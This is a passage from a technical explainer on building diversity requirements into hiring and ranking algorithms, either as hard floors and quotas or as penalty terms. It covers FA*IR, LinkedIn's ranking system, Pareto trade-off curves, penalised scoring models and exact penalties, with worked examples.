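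The employer should choose among these remedies before seeing any scores. Relaxing or tightening a constraint after seeing the results looks much like what New Haven did in *Ricci*, and people may suspect that someone had a particular candidate in mind.

### Ranked lists

A recruiter may stop reading a ranked list at any point, so an engineer can apply the floor to the first two names, the first three, and so on.

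In Zehlike and colleagues' university example, requiring at least two women among the top four produces a list with scores of 14, 12, 11 and 8, with the women in third and fourth place. Requiring balance in every top portion of the list moves the woman with 11 above the man with 12. Both lists total 45, so quality loss measured as a simple sum does not reflect the reordering. The survey also describes a measure that gives lower positions less weight by dividing each score by log₂(position + 1). On that measure, the list sorted purely by score totals 31.4, the list with only the two-woman minimum 30.5, and the reordered list 30.4.

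Suppose the ten applicants must be ranked so that group B makes up at least 40% of the list, rounded down, wherever it is cut off. The third and fifth names then have to come from B. The list begins with scores of 92, 88, 83, 85 and 76, instead of the 92, 88, 85, 83 and 81 that ranking by score alone would give.

FA\*IR (Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues, 2017) introduced an early algorithm for ranked lists. It tests the list at each position against one built at random, in which each name independently has probability *p* of coming from the protected group. It doesn't require an exact share, because a fair process would often miss it by chance. If *p* is 0.4, the chance that the first four names include nobody from the group is 13%, and for the first five it is 8%. With a threshold of 10%, the list therefore needs one member of the group by the fifth position, a second by the ninth and a third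 by the twelfth. Testing at every position gives a fair list many chances to fail, so the method lowers the threshold to compensate. For a list of 100 with *p* at 0.5, the threshold at each position drops from 10% to about 2%.

The algorithm then fills the list from the top. Where the table of minimum numbers requires someone from the protected group, it takes the highest-scoring member left, and otherwise it takes the highest-scoring person left from either group. This keeps each group in score order. It also minimizes the largest score gap between a rejected applicant and a lower-scoring one on the list, a gap that shows how much the requirement disadvantages an individual. The method handles only one protected group, and if that group runs out, the lower part of the list may fail the test. The method is also much more lenient than requiring an exact share. The ten applicants, ranked by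 score alone, would pass the unadjusted test at 40%.

LinkedIn adopted a stricter version for its recruiter search. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) sets a target share for each group. For every k, the number of candidates from a group in the top k results must equal its target share of k, rounded down (the minimum) or up (the maximum). The simplest of the paper's algorithms fills the positions in order. If any groups are about to fall below their minimums, it takes the highest-scoring candidate from those groups. Otherwise, it takes the highest-scoring candidate from the groups still below their maximums.

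With several groups this can fail, because two groups may each need another member at the same position to meet their minimums, and only one person can go there. LinkedIn's engineers therefore wrote a more cautious version that looks ahead. In their example, three groups have targets of 55%, 30% and 15%, and the first nine names are split five, three and one. The tenth place could go to the first or the third group. The cautious version chooses the first group because it will need another member by position 11, while the third group won't need one until position 14.

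In a live experiment, the number of searches with representative results nearly tripled, and LinkedIn found no statistically significant change in its business metrics. It then extended the system to all users of LinkedIn Recruiter. The business metrics are good evidence that recruiters kept using the product as before, but much weaker evidence about the quality of the people they hired, which the metrics did not measure directly.

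### Applicants who belong to several groups

Filling the floors one at a time can miss the highest-scoring selection when groups overlap. Suppose an employer has two places and wants at least one woman and at least one disabled person. The applicants are a man who scores 95, a woman who scores 90, a disabled man who scores 85 and a disabled woman who scores 84. Taking the best woman and then the best disabled person gives a total of 175. But the disabled woman meets both floors, so the employer can give the other place to the man who scores 95, for a total of 179.

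This assumes that one person can count towards both floors. Aygün and Turhan call that "one-to-all" counting and compare it with "one-to-one" counting, where each person can fill only one reserved place. Under one-to-one counting, the employer in the example would have to select the 90 and the 85. The total is 4 lower, but two people benefit from the reserved places instead of one. Aygün and Turhan prove that one-to-all counting never gives a weaker selection, while one-to-one counting guarantees at least as many beneficiaries as there are reserved places. Indian law does not specify which to use for traits such as sex and disability, though the state of Odisha requires one-to-all counting. An engineer told to "reserve one place for women and one for disabled people" needs to ask which method is meant.

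When floors overlap, whether the highest-scoring applicant is selected can also depend on whether the lowest-scoring one applies. Without the disabled woman in the example, the employer has to select the woman with 90 and the disabled man with 85, which excludes the man with 95. If she applies, the employer selects her and the man with 95 instead. The employer would find this hard to explain to the two people who lost their places. Aygün and Turhan show that any rule that meets such overlapping floors without sacrificing merit unnecessarily will sometimes have this effect.

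The problem disappears if the groups are nested, meaning each smaller group lies wholly inside a larger one. India reserves 4% of certain posts for disabled people and, within that, 1% for people who are blind or have low vision. Brazil's 2012 law reserves half of federal university places for students from public schools, then divides those places by family income, and then by race. The algorithm fills the innermost floors first and counts those people towards the larger groups. It then fills whatever remains of the outer floors and gives the other places to the best applicants left.

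Aygün and Turhan prove that, under one-to-all counting, this gives the strongest possible selection. Its best member ranks at least as high as the best member of any other valid selection, its second best ranks at least as high as the other's second best, and so on. The result depends only on the order of the applicants, so it holds even if the gaps between scores mean very little.

An algorithm can still efficiently handle two traits that are not nested, such as sex and ethnicity, by treating the selection as a network flow problem. The network has a junction for each sex and each ethnic group, and each applicant is a pipe connecting their two junctions. Selecting an applicant sends one unit through their pipe. The floors and ceilings limit how much passes through each junction, and *k* units must pass through the network in total. Standard methods then find the flow with the highest total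 score. Celis and colleagues prove a more general result by turning the selection into a closely related matching problem. Their result holds for any groups, as long as nobody belongs to more than two.

With three or more groups per person, the general problem is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the problem. Even deciding whether a valid selection exists is NP-hard. Celis and colleagues prove this by translating vertex cover, a problem known to be NP-hard, into a hiring problem. Vertex cover can be described as placing *k* guards at the junctions of a road network so that every road has a guard on at least one end. Each junction becomes an applicant, and each road becomes a group of two applicants, at least one of whom must be selected. A valid selection of *k* people then shows where to place the guards.

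That proof needs the number of groups to grow with the number of applicants, but an employer usually has only a few groups. Two sexes, five ethnic groups, two age bands and disability status produce just 40 combinations. People with the same combination are interchangeable under the constraints, so an algorithm only has to decide how many to take from each combination and then pick the best people in it. *Local Search for Fair Max-Min Diversification* (2026) uses this idea to find a valid selection or show that none exists. The running time grows moderately with the size of the pool if the number of groups is fixed, but extremely fast as the employer adds groups.

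Citizens' assemblies provide some practical evidence, since their organisers draw members by lottery while meeting quotas on several traits. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) describes an algorithm that counts the valid panels and gives each the same chance of selection, which is harder than finding one valid panel. It worked on 78 of 86 real problems, and the other eight had unusually many quotas. The hardness results are therefore probably not a serious obstacle for an ordinary employer with quotas on a few traits.

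Tight, overlapping constraints can still greatly lower the score of the best selection allowed. In one election constructed by Celis and colleagues, two seats must include at least one member of each of five overlapping groups. Only one pair of candidates qualifies, and it scores 200 on voters' preferences, compared with 9,800 for the best pair overall. Dropping one of the five floors makes the best pair valid. The example is deliberately extreme, but it is a good reason to solve the problem again without each floor in turn and see how much the score rises.

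### Extra rules and other objectives

Employers often have further conditions, such as no more than two hires per office. For many of these conditions, the permitted selections form what mathematicians call a matroid: removing people from a permitted selection always leaves a permitted one, and a smaller permitted selection can always gain someone from a larger one and remain permitted. *Improved Algorithms for Fair Matroid Submodular Maximization* (Mahabadi, Sarkar and Tarnawski, 2025) combines such a condition with minimums and maximums for groups that do not overlap. To maximize total score, an existing algorithm efficiently finds the exact best selection.

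The problem is harder when the objective has diminishing returns, so that a person's value depends on who else is selected. A second Spanish speaker, for example, may add less to a team than the first. One earlier algorithm guaranteed only half of each floor, rounded down, so it could select nobody from a group with a floor of one. The new algorithm always respects the ceilings and meets any chosen fraction of each floor on average, but the guaranteed value falls as that fraction rises. If the employer asks for 90% of each floor, the algorithm guarantees only about 5% of the best possible value.

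These are worst-case guarantees, and in the paper's experiments the selections were worth nearly as much as those of a method that ignored the floors. A bigger problem for hiring is that the algorithm meets the floors only on average. A single run can miss one, so an employer with a legal quota would have to check the result and could not treat the algorithm as a true hard constraint.

*Fair Diversity Maximization via Local Search* (Ansari, Azizeddin and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that meets group quotas exactly. It aims to maximize the distance between the two most similar items selected, which might suit an employer who wants a shortlist with varied skills. The algorithm starts with a selection that meets every quota, then repeatedly exchanges items that are too similar, keeping the number from each group unchanged. The resulting distance is within a factor of two of the best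 possible for two groups, and within a factor of four for any fixed number of groups. Earlier guarantees worsened with each additional group.

### Constraining the weights instead of the list

All these methods use group labels to decide who is selected. Occupational psychologists developed an alternative that constrains the scoring formula instead. De Corte (1999), in *Weighing job performance predictors*, considered how an employer should weight several tests when combining them into one score. His programme finds the weights that maximise the expected quality of the people selected, while ensuring that the employer selects the intended share of applicants and that the impact ratio stays within acceptable bounds, such as at least 0.8. The programme is nonlinear because the impact ratio does not change in proportion to the weights.

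The employer can run the programme before anyone applies, using estimates of each test's validity, the group differences on each test and the correlations between tests. Every applicant then gets a score from the same formula. Sackett and colleagues give the example of an employer that selects a quarter of applicants using a cognitive test, a structured interview, a measure of conscientiousness and a questionnaire about the applicant's background. The weights with the best expected performance give an impact ratio of 0.37. Using conscientiousness alone raises the ratio to 0.93 but lowers expected performance from 0.80 to 0.28 standard deviations above the average. A programme that requires a ratio of at least 0.8 has to search for weights between these extremes.

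De Corte's constraint applies to the expected result, which can differ from the result in a real pool. According to Sackett and colleagues, a test with a *d* of only 0.1 has an expected impact ratio of 0.84 when the employer selects 10% of the majority group. But in their pool of 300, the ratio falls below 0.8 in 24% of samples when *d* is 0 and in 53% when *d* is 0.2. Weights that satisfy the constraint in expectation could therefore fail it in a quarter to a half of recruitment rounds of that size.

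*Generalizing Fair Top-k Selection* (Cai, 2026) applies the constraint to the actual pool instead. In its example, a college gives equal weight to school grades and an admissions test, and its top 500 applicants include 150 women and 30 Black applicants. The college wants at least 200 women and 50 Black applicants. The algorithm searches for weights close to the original 0.5, say between 0.45 and 0.55, that meet both minimums. If there are none, it reports failure, and the college has to decide whether a larger change, such as 0.6 and 0.4, is still a reasonable way to judge applicants.

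Cai changes the weights partly for legal reasons, since using different criteria for different groups risks a case like *Ricci*. But reweighting the tests after seeing the applicants' results carries a similar risk, and if the search is run on past applicants instead, the guarantee no longer holds for the new pool.

Cai counts a set of weights as fair if at least one way of breaking ties meets the floors, so someone may still have to use group labels to choose among tied applicants. Ties also make the problem NP-hard when there are many groups, even with only two tests. With few groups and few places, checking whether given weights are fair takes time roughly proportional to the size of the pool.

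De Corte's programme covers only one stage of selection and treats adverse impact purely as a limit. De Corte, Lievens and Sackett (2007), in *Combining predictors to achieve optimal trade-offs between selection quality and adverse impact*, later described this as an important limitation. An employer that values both quality and diversity learns the best weights for an adverse impact ratio of 0.8, but not whether 0.75 would have brought much better performance or whether 0.85 would have hardly reduced it. To find out, the employer has to treat diversity as a second objective and trace the trade-off curve between quality and diversity.

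## Writing the requirement as a penalty

An engineer can add a penalty either to the step that selects applicants or to the training of the model that scores them. At the selection step, the scores already exist, and the algorithm subtracts points from a selection's total if it includes too few members of a group. This penalty can count a group's places exactly in one pool. In training, the penalty changes how much each piece of information about an applicant counts towards the score. Because it works on averages over past applicants, it narrows the gap between groups' scores without guaranteeing how many people from each group reach a shortlist.

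### Charging for each missing place

The employer in the ten-applicant example wants two of the four places to go to group B. If b is the number of people selected from B, the algorithm looks for the selection with the highest value of

total score − λ × max(0, 2 − b)

The term max(0, 2 − b) is the number of missing places, and it stays at zero once B has two. For each possible b, the best selection takes the highest scorers in each group, which leaves only five selections to compare:

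| Selected from B | Best total score | Places missing | Value after the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 346 | 2 | 346 − 2λ |
| 1 | 348 | 1 | 348 − λ |
| 2 | 339 | 0 | 339 |
| 3 | 323 | 0 | 323 |
| 4 | 296 | 0 | 296 |

When λ is 5, selecting one person from B is worth 343, more than the 339 from selecting two, so the algorithm selects one and the requirement is not met. When λ is 12, selecting one is worth only 336, so the algorithm selects two. The two selections tie when λ is 9, the quality lost by giving B a second place, and above that the algorithm selects two. Raising λ further never makes it select a third person from B, because the penalty is already zero.

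The effect is all or nothing here because only one place is in question. When a group is several places short, raising the weight fills them one at a time, starting with the place that lowers the total score least. With two groups that do not overlap, the algorithm can start from the top scorers and repeatedly replace the lowest-scoring selected member of A with the highest-scoring unselected member of B, until B reaches its target or the next swap would lower the total score by more than λ. It can stop at the first swap that exceeds λ because each swap lowers the total by at least as much as the one before. If scores run from 0 to 100, no swap can lower the total by more than 100 points, so a weight above 100 gives the same result as a hard floor whenever the pool can meet the floor.

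The shape of the penalty also affects how many places B gets. If the target were three places for B, a charge of λ for each missing place would give B a second place once λ passes 9 and a third once it passes 16. If the charge is instead λ times the square of the number of missing places, going from two missing to one reduces it by 3λ, so B gets its second place once λ passes 3, but the third still requires λ to pass 16. Squaring suits an employer who cares much more about large shortfalls than about missing the target by one.

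A penalty also works when no selection can meet the requirement. No choice of four from the ten applicants satisfies the four-fifths rule, but an algorithm that subtracts λ times the amount by which the impact ratio falls below 0.8 always returns a selection. When λ is above 54, that selection has two people from B and a ratio of 0.67, the closest to 0.8 that the pool allows. This λ is larger than before only because it applies to a whole unit of the ratio, and it amounts to about half a point for each hundredth.

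### Paying a flat bonus

Some designs reward every member of the group who is selected, with no target. The algorithm maximises the total score plus λ × b. Up to a λ of 16, it makes the same choices as the shortfall penalty, selecting one person from B when λ is below 9 and two when λ is between 9 and 16. But it selects three people from B when λ is between 16 and 27, and all four when λ is above 27. The last swap replaces the best applicant in the pool, who scored 92, with the weakest member of B, who scored 65.

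The flat bonus amounts to adding λ points to the score of everyone in group B. With a λ of 10, B's scores become 93, 86, 82 and 75, and the top four in the pool are two people from A and two from B. Because the bonus only requires adding to scores, it is easy to build into existing software. It is also a clear example of the score adjustment that the US Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids for employment tests.

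An employer who wants two people from B therefore has to set a flat bonus between 9 and 16, and cannot know that range before seeing the scores. If the employer guesses 20, the algorithm selects three people from B and the quality loss rises from 9 to 25. With a shortfall penalty of 20, it would still have selected two. A bonus that applies only to the first two people from B always leads to the same choice as a shortfall penalty, because the two differ by a constant (2λ).

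### Penalising the scoring model

A model that learns from past performance ratings will reproduce any gaps between groups in those ratings, since that makes its predictions more accurate. *New Strategies for Addressing the Diversity–Validity Dilemma With Big Data* (Rottman, Gardner and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of managers who rate men lower than women. A phrase such as "my husband" can then raise an applicant's predicted score because it suggests the applicant is a woman, even if it has nothing to do with how well she would work.

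Their remedy, which they call multipenalty optimization, adds a term to the quantity that training minimises:

total cost = Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + α Σ wⱼ² + β Σ (mₖ − m)²

The first term measures prediction error by adding up the squared differences between each past employee *i*'s performance rating, y, and the model's prediction, ŷ. With this term alone, the method would be ordinary regression.

The second term limits the size of the coefficients w, which set how much each predictor counts. It guards against overfitting, where a model learns patterns that occurred by chance in the training data, such as an unusual word that a few good employees happened to use. Regression with these two terms is called ridge regression, a standard method.

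The third term is the diversity penalty. For each group *k*, training subtracts the overall average predicted score, m, from the group's average, mₖ, and squares the result. The penalty is the sum of these squares, multiplied by a weight, β. Suppose two-thirds of applicants are in a group that averages 2.3 and the rest are in a group that averages 2.0. The overall average is 2.2, and the penalty before weighting is 0.1² + 0.2², or 0.05. Halving the gap between the groups would cut the penalty to a quarter. The sum can include groups by sex, ethnicity and age at once, with the same β for all of them.

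Training uses the ratings only in the first term and the group labels only in the third. A rejected applicant has no rating but can still count towards the group averages, so the penalty can cover the whole pool. The finished model does not use the labels, but it is unsettled whether that makes it lawful in the United States.

Training can reduce the third term without changing the ranking of applicants, by squeezing everyone's predictions closer together. The error term limits this, but an engineer should still judge the result by *d* or the impact ratio, which squeezing does not affect.

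### What happened to 32,989 teaching applicants

Rottman and colleagues tested the penalty on recorded video interviews from 32,989 people who had applied to one US organisation for school teaching jobs. Each applicant answered four questions, and the average transcript ran to 1,686 words. The researchers turned the transcripts into 16,285 predictors. A language model supplied 768 of these, and the rest recorded whether the applicant had used a particular word. The researchers did not use facial expressions or tone of voice. Human raters had made the real hiring decisions, and the organisation had later rated the performance of 13,518 of those it hired.

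The researchers trained the model on 70% of the applicants and tested it on the rest. The table shows selected weights. A negative *d* means that Black applicants scored lower on average than white applicants, or that applicants aged 40 and over scored lower than younger ones. The last column converts the Black–white *d* into the impact ratio it would produce if 15% of white applicants passed and scores followed a normal distribution. That conversion is an illustration, not one of the study's results.

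| Penalty weight β | Validity | Black–white *d* | Age *d* | Implied Black–white impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.556 | −0.617 | −0.515 | 0.33 |
| 0.3 | 0.543 | −0.412 | −0.301 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.521 | −0.240 | −0.168 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.501 | −0.128 | −0.087 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.488 | −0.071 | −0.047 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.482 | −0.046 | −0.030 | 0.93 |

A penalty weight of 0.3 removed a third of the Black–white gap, and the fall in validity was not statistically significant. A weight of 100 removed 93% of the gap and lowered validity by 0.074. Most of that change had happened by a weight of 3, and raising the weight from 30 to 100 had almost no effect.

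The penalty worked by slightly changing thousands of coefficients. One predictor that favoured higher-scoring groups lost more than half its weight as β rose from 0 to 10. Another, which had slightly lowered applicants' scores, began to raise them because a positive coefficient narrowed the gaps between groups. An employer would find that reversal difficult to explain to an applicant, and Rottman and colleagues concede that the altered weights are hard to interpret.

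### Removing predictors instead

Companies that sell hiring software often say they reduce bias by deleting the predictors that cause it. Rottman and colleagues tested a systematic version of this approach. In each round, they calculated how much each predictor contributed to the gaps between groups relative to its influence on the score, deleted the worst 100 and retrained the model. After 40 rounds, they had removed 4,000 predictors, about a quarter of the total.

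Deletion shrank the Black–white *d* to −0.073 but reduced validity to 0.418. The penalty achieved almost the same *d*, −0.071, with a validity of 0.488. Deletion also overshot on sex, moving men's scores from slightly below women's to slightly above them.

Deletion did worse partly because a word that helps to predict good teaching but also differs between groups must be either kept or removed, whereas the penalty can reduce its coefficient. After deletion, the model will also still reproduce the gaps in the ratings through the remaining predictors, because doing so improves its fit. The penalty offsets some of that improvement.

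All five authors worked for HireVue, which sells video interview software, so they had a commercial interest in the result. They offer their code and anonymised data, which makes the work easier to check than most vendors' claims, but the data have weaknesses.

HireVue's software inferred sex, ethnicity and age from applicants' names and still images from their videos, with a reported accuracy of 99% for sex, 87% for ethnicity and 91% for age. It put about 86% of the applicants it could classify in the under-40 group. If that share is roughly right, labelling everybody as under 40 would have been nearly as accurate as the software. Errors in group labels usually make groups look more alike than they are, so the true remaining gaps were probably somewhat larger than the table shows.

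Only 41% of applicants were hired and given performance ratings, so nobody knows how well the penalised model would have predicted the performance of rejected applicants. Each rating came from a single question about how good the instructor seemed to be, and the ratings differed between groups, with a Black–white *d* of −0.444. As the penalty closed the gap in scores, the scores matched the ratings less well, which is a fault if the ratings were fair and an improvement if they were biased.

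Another alternative to the penalty is to change the training data. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment that gave the model extra examples of high-performing minority employees until the groups in the training data looked alike. The score gaps between groups shrank only slightly, and accuracy fell slightly.

### Trade-off curves

The table of weights for the teaching jobs is a rough version of a trade-off curve, which shows the best quality available at each level of diversity. Each point on the curve is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other option improves quality or diversity without worsening the other. De Corte and colleagues applied this idea to weighting employment tests.

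Their method first finds the weights that maximise quality alone, then those that maximise the impact ratio alone. It then solves a series of problems between those two ends, spaced so that the answers spread evenly along the curve. In their example, an employer hires 15% of a pool that is a quarter Black and three quarters white. The employer combines the same four measures as in Sackett and colleagues' example, and the last four columns of the table show the weight on each. Performance is in standard deviations above the average applicant.

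| Impact ratio | Expected performance of those hired | Cognitive test | Interview | Conscientiousness | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| 0.59 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| 0.68 | 0.63 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| 0.80 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0 |
| 0.87 | 0.35 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

Moving from the first row to the second lowers expected performance by 5% and increases the number of Black applicants hired by about half, from 14 to roughly 21 if there are 1,000 applicants for 150 places. Later steps reduce performance far more. Raising the ratio from 0.68 to 0.80 lowers it by 0.16 of a standard deviation, four times as much as the first step, for a smaller gain in diversity. De Corte's earlier programme would have given the employer only the row at 0.80.

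The curve also shows how much an employer can lose by choosing weights badly. At an impact ratio of 0.48, the best combination of the four measures gives an expected performance of 0.74 and the worst gives 0.52, so an employer who uses the worst combination loses quality without gaining diversity.

A penalty weight corresponds to a point on the curve, because it sets the rate at which the employer trades quality for diversity. De Corte and colleagues advise against choosing that rate first. Few managers could say in advance that diversity should get 24% of the weight and quality 76%, the weighting behind the second row, but they could probably say whether they would give up 5% of expected performance to hire 50% more Black applicants.

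Their curve is a forecast, because it came from published averages for each test and assumed normally distributed scores. Training a penalised model at several weights and plotting the results takes less computation. *Addressing the Diversity-Validity Dilemma in Personnel Selection* (Speer, Hickman and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches in simulations that varied the number of tests, their validity, the gaps between groups, the sample size and the share of minority applicants. The penalty and Pareto weighting balanced diversity and validity about equally well. The penalty did better in samples below about 150 people when the model used answers to individual questions. Pareto weighting also became slow with many predictors, which would rule it out for a model with as many as the 16,285 in the teaching study.

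Speer and colleagues also applied the penalty to six real assessments. The resulting scores were similar in validity to those from ordinary scoring methods and carried a lower risk of adverse impact. This supports the method better than the original study alone, because the researchers were based at universities and the result held in several settings.

### Why the curve shrinks

A trade-off curve looks better on the data used to draw it than on new applicants. The method searches for weights that give high quality and small gaps in one sample, and some of what it finds is due to chance. Psychologists call this drop on new data shrinkage, and it affects diversity as well as validity.

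Song, Wee and Newman (2017), in *Diversity shrinkage*, measured the effect by simulation. When the employer combined a cognitive test with other kinds of measure, such as personality tests, the loss of diversity was sizeable in samples of 500 or fewer. When it combined several cognitive tests, the loss was usually negligible with as few as 100 people. Shrinkage was also larger at points on the curve with a larger predicted gain in diversity, so those predictions are the least reliable. Even so, with at least 100 people, the optimised weights usually did better on new data than equal weights.

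Six years later, Song, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Adverse Impact Reduction and Job Performance Optimization via Pareto-Optimal Weighting*, offered two remedies. One is a formula that estimates how far the whole curve will shrink, much as statisticians adjust the fit of a regression for the number of predictors. According to the published code, *Pareto-Optimal Shrinkage Formula*, its inputs include the sample size, the weights at each point on the curve, and the predictors' correlations with performance and race. The other limits the size of the weights during the search, as ridge regression does, so that the curve shrinks less. An employer with enough data can check more simply by fitting the weights without some people's data and drawing the curve from those people's results.

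Better measures can move the whole curve outward, giving the employer more diversity at the same quality. Wee, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Adverse Impact by Hiring on Vocational Interests*, found that selecting people who enjoy social or routine office tasks for jobs that involve them could have this effect. The finding comes from combined estimates in earlier research, not from actual hires. Still, an employer that has only bad options on its curve may gain more from a new measure than from adjusting the penalty weight again.

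### Searching without a weight

Geden and Andrews (2021), in *Fair and Interpretable Algorithmic Hiring Using Evolutionary Many-Objective Optimization*, criticise penalties because results can be sensitive to the penalty's weight, and because some points on a trade-off curve are never the best choice, whatever the weight.

A penalty can exclude a possible selection whatever its weight. Suppose an employer with two places sets floors of one woman and one disabled person, and subtracts λ from the total score for each unmet floor. The applicants are two men who score 95 and 94, a woman who scores 80 and a disabled woman who scores 79. The two men total 189 and meet neither floor. The man with 95 and the woman with 80 total 175 and meet one. The same man and the disabled woman total 174 and meet both. The algorithm selects the two men when λ is below 7.5, and the man and the disabled woman when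 it is above. It never selects the pair that meets one floor. That hardly matters here, because meeting the second floor lowers the total by only one more point, but in other cases the excluded pair could be the compromise the employer wanted.

Geden and Andrews used evolutionary algorithms, which need no penalty weight. The algorithms started with 300 sets of test weights, made randomly altered copies and kept those that no other set beat on every objective, repeating this for up to 800 generations. The six to eight objectives were several supervisor ratings and separate fairness measures for women, Black applicants and Latino applicants. The weights in each set had to be multiples of 0.05 and add up to one, so that a manager could read the resulting formula. The researchers discarded any formula that failed the four-fifths rule in the training data for any group.

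They tested the method on 377 managers, 922 sales staff and 416 bankers at three large companies, against formulas that occupational psychologists had written for the same jobs. The best evolutionary algorithms found a better range of options in all three cases. On average, about half of the psychologists' 20 formulas for the sales job remained unbeaten, compared with fewer than two of the five for each of the other jobs. The psychologists had seen all the data, including data on the people used for testing, which should have helped them.

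Both researchers worked for Modern Hire, another vendor of hiring software. They also trained and tested the algorithm on current employees, who may differ from applicants. Giving it more detailed information improved the results for sales staff but worsened them for the two smaller groups. This could be a sign of overfitting, although the researchers blame the small minimum weight that every extra measure received.

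Other software is now designed to find points on the curve without a single hand-picked weight. In *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization*, Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel (2026) released badr, a free toolbox that nests one optimisation inside another and is meant to work with any measure of fairness.

### A programme that used its curve

Noray and Natarajan (2025), in *A Possibility Frontier Approach to Diverse Talent Selection*, describe what happened when an unnamed organisation that finds and supports talented young people saw its own trade-off curve. Each year the organisation selects 500 finalists from 2,000 to 3,000 applicants, with targets for sex, country and socio-economic background.

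With so many overlapping groups, no computer can compare every possible set of finalists. Choosing 2,000 people from 10,000, for example, allows about 10²¹⁷¹ different selections. The researchers gave each set a score that combined its average performance rating with its closeness to the targets. For a given weight on diversity, their algorithm started with nobody and kept adding the person who raised the combined score most. It repeated this for a range of weights to trace the curve. If the diversity score has diminishing returns, this method is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible combined score, and in practice it may come much closer.

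The 2021 finalists were well inside the curve. By the researchers' measures, the programme could have chosen a set that was 18.5% more diverse with no loss of performance, or one that performed 17.8% better with no loss of diversity. For 2022, the figures were 14.6% and 24.1%. The researchers showed the programme the curve before the 2023 selection, and it chose finalists who were almost exactly on it.

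Since the algorithm finds only an approximate curve, the earlier selections may have been even further from the best available. But the researchers and the programme agreed on these measures of diversity and performance in 2023, so the earlier selectors were not trying to maximise them. The selectors also considered qualities that the measures left out, and may have had good reasons for some choices that look inefficient. The study covers one programme, has no comparison group, and measures performance by assessors' scores rather than by what the finalists later achieved. Still, it suggests that people who want both diversity and high scores can miss easy improvements when they cannot see the alternatives.

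### Setting the weight

No standard value exists for a penalty weight. In Rottman and colleagues' formula, the prediction error is a sum over all rated employees, while the diversity term is a sum over a handful of groups. Doubling the number of employees roughly doubles the first and leaves the second alone, so a β of 1 means something different in every data set. An engineer has to find the weight by experiment:

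1. Train the model with no penalty and check its validity on people left out of training. If it does not predict performance, a penalty won't fix it.
2. Ask the employer to state a limit before seeing any curve for the job, such as a maximum fall in validity of 5% or a minimum expected impact ratio of 0.8.
3. Retrain at widely spaced weights. Rottman and colleagues suggest 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100.
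4. Plot validity against the gap for each pair of groups, using people left out of training, and convert the gaps into impact ratios at the share of applicants the employer expects to pass.
5. Try more weights around the limit and choose the lowest one that meets the diversity target, or the highest one that stays within the permitted loss.
6. Test the chosen model once on a third set of people, because picking the best of several results makes that result look slightly too good.
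7. Fix the weight before the vacancy opens, and repeat the process if the job, the ratings or the mix of applicants changes.

In the teaching data, limiting the loss of validity to 5% means keeping validity above 0.528, which allows a weight somewhere between 0.3 and 1. If 15% of white applicants pass, a weight of 1 gives an implied impact ratio of only 0.67. Reaching 0.8 takes a weight of about 3 and lowers validity by 10%, so the employer cannot meet both limits and must decide which to relax. If half of white applicants passed, a weight of 1 would bring the ratio to about 0.81. The same model could therefore need a much smaller penalty for an early screen than for a final choice.

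A selection penalty is easier to set because λ is measured in score points. The employer can rerun past vacancies, list how many points each swap would have lost, and decide how many points to give up for a place. To estimate the difference in performance, the employer can divide the difference in scores by the standard deviation of scores and multiply by the validity. In the ten-applicant example, the swap loses 9 points and the standard deviation is about 7.6. If the validity is 0.3 and scores predict performance equally well in both groups, the person who gains the place would be expected to perform about 0.36 of a standard deviation below the person who loses it. With a validity of 0.1, the difference would be 0.12, and an employer might reasonably accept a higher λ.

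## Choosing between the two forms

The two forms often select the same people. In the ten-applicant example, a floor of two places for group B and a penalty of 12 points for each missing place both select the applicants who scored 92, 88, 83 and 76. An employer still has to choose because the forms behave differently when the pool makes the requirement hard to meet, when the scores change scale, or when the penalty measures something other than places.

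### The price of the last place

A Lagrange multiplier is the rate at which the best possible result worsens as a requirement tightens. For a floor, it is the drop in the best total score caused by the last required place. In the example, the best total is 348 with at least one person from B and 339 with at least two, so the multiplier for a floor of two is 9. Strictly, any number from 9 to 16 qualifies, because requiring a third person would lower the total by another 16, but only the lowest matters here. A floor of one has a multiplier of zero because selection on score alone already meets it.

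An employer with a hard constraint can find this number by lowering the floor by one and solving again. The number is useful even if nobody intends to use a penalty, because it is the only sign of how much merit the employer gives up to meet the floor.

The multiplier also explains why a large enough penalty gives the same result as a floor. A selection one place short of the floor can beat the best permitted total, 339, by at most 9 points. One two places short can beat it by at most 18, and in this pool by only 7. If λ is above 9, the penalty for the missing places is always larger than the gain, so every selection that breaks the floor scores less than 339 after the penalty. Selections that meet the floor have no penalty, so the best of them is chosen.

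Mathematicians call a penalty with this property exact. *Beyond Distribution Matching* (2026), a paper on training AI models, gives two general conditions for a penalty to be exact when there are several requirements. Each requirement's weight must be larger than its multiplier, and the multipliers must limit how much any solution can gain by breaking the requirements, as 9 does here. The second condition fails for some overlapping traits.

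The shape of a penalty also affects whether it can give the same answer as a hard constraint. In *A Path Algorithm for Constrained Estimation*, Zhou and Lange (2011) contrast penalties on the size of a violation, which match the constraint exactly once the weight is large enough, with penalties on its square, which only get closer as the weight grows. Suppose a scoring model has a gap of 0.6 between two groups, and the loss of accuracy is the square of the amount by which training narrows the gap. With a squared penalty of weight β, the remaining gap is 0.6/(1 + β), which is 0.3 at a weight of 1, 0.06 at 9 and never zero. With a penalty on the gap itself, training closes it completely at a weight of 1.2. Rottman and colleagues' diversity penalty is squared, so it narrows the gap between group averages in training but never closes it. A squared penalty on the number of missing places does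 match the constraint exactly at a large enough weight, because places are counted in whole numbers.

According to *Sharp-Peak Functions for Exactly Penalizing Binary Integer Programming* (2025), the weight needed in the traditional theory depends on the solution of the original problem, but an engineer who already had that solution would not need the penalty. A safe weight is easy to find when selecting people, though. Any λ larger than the number of places times the range of possible scores is enough, whether or not the groups overlap, because no selection can gain more than that by falling one or more places short of the requirement.

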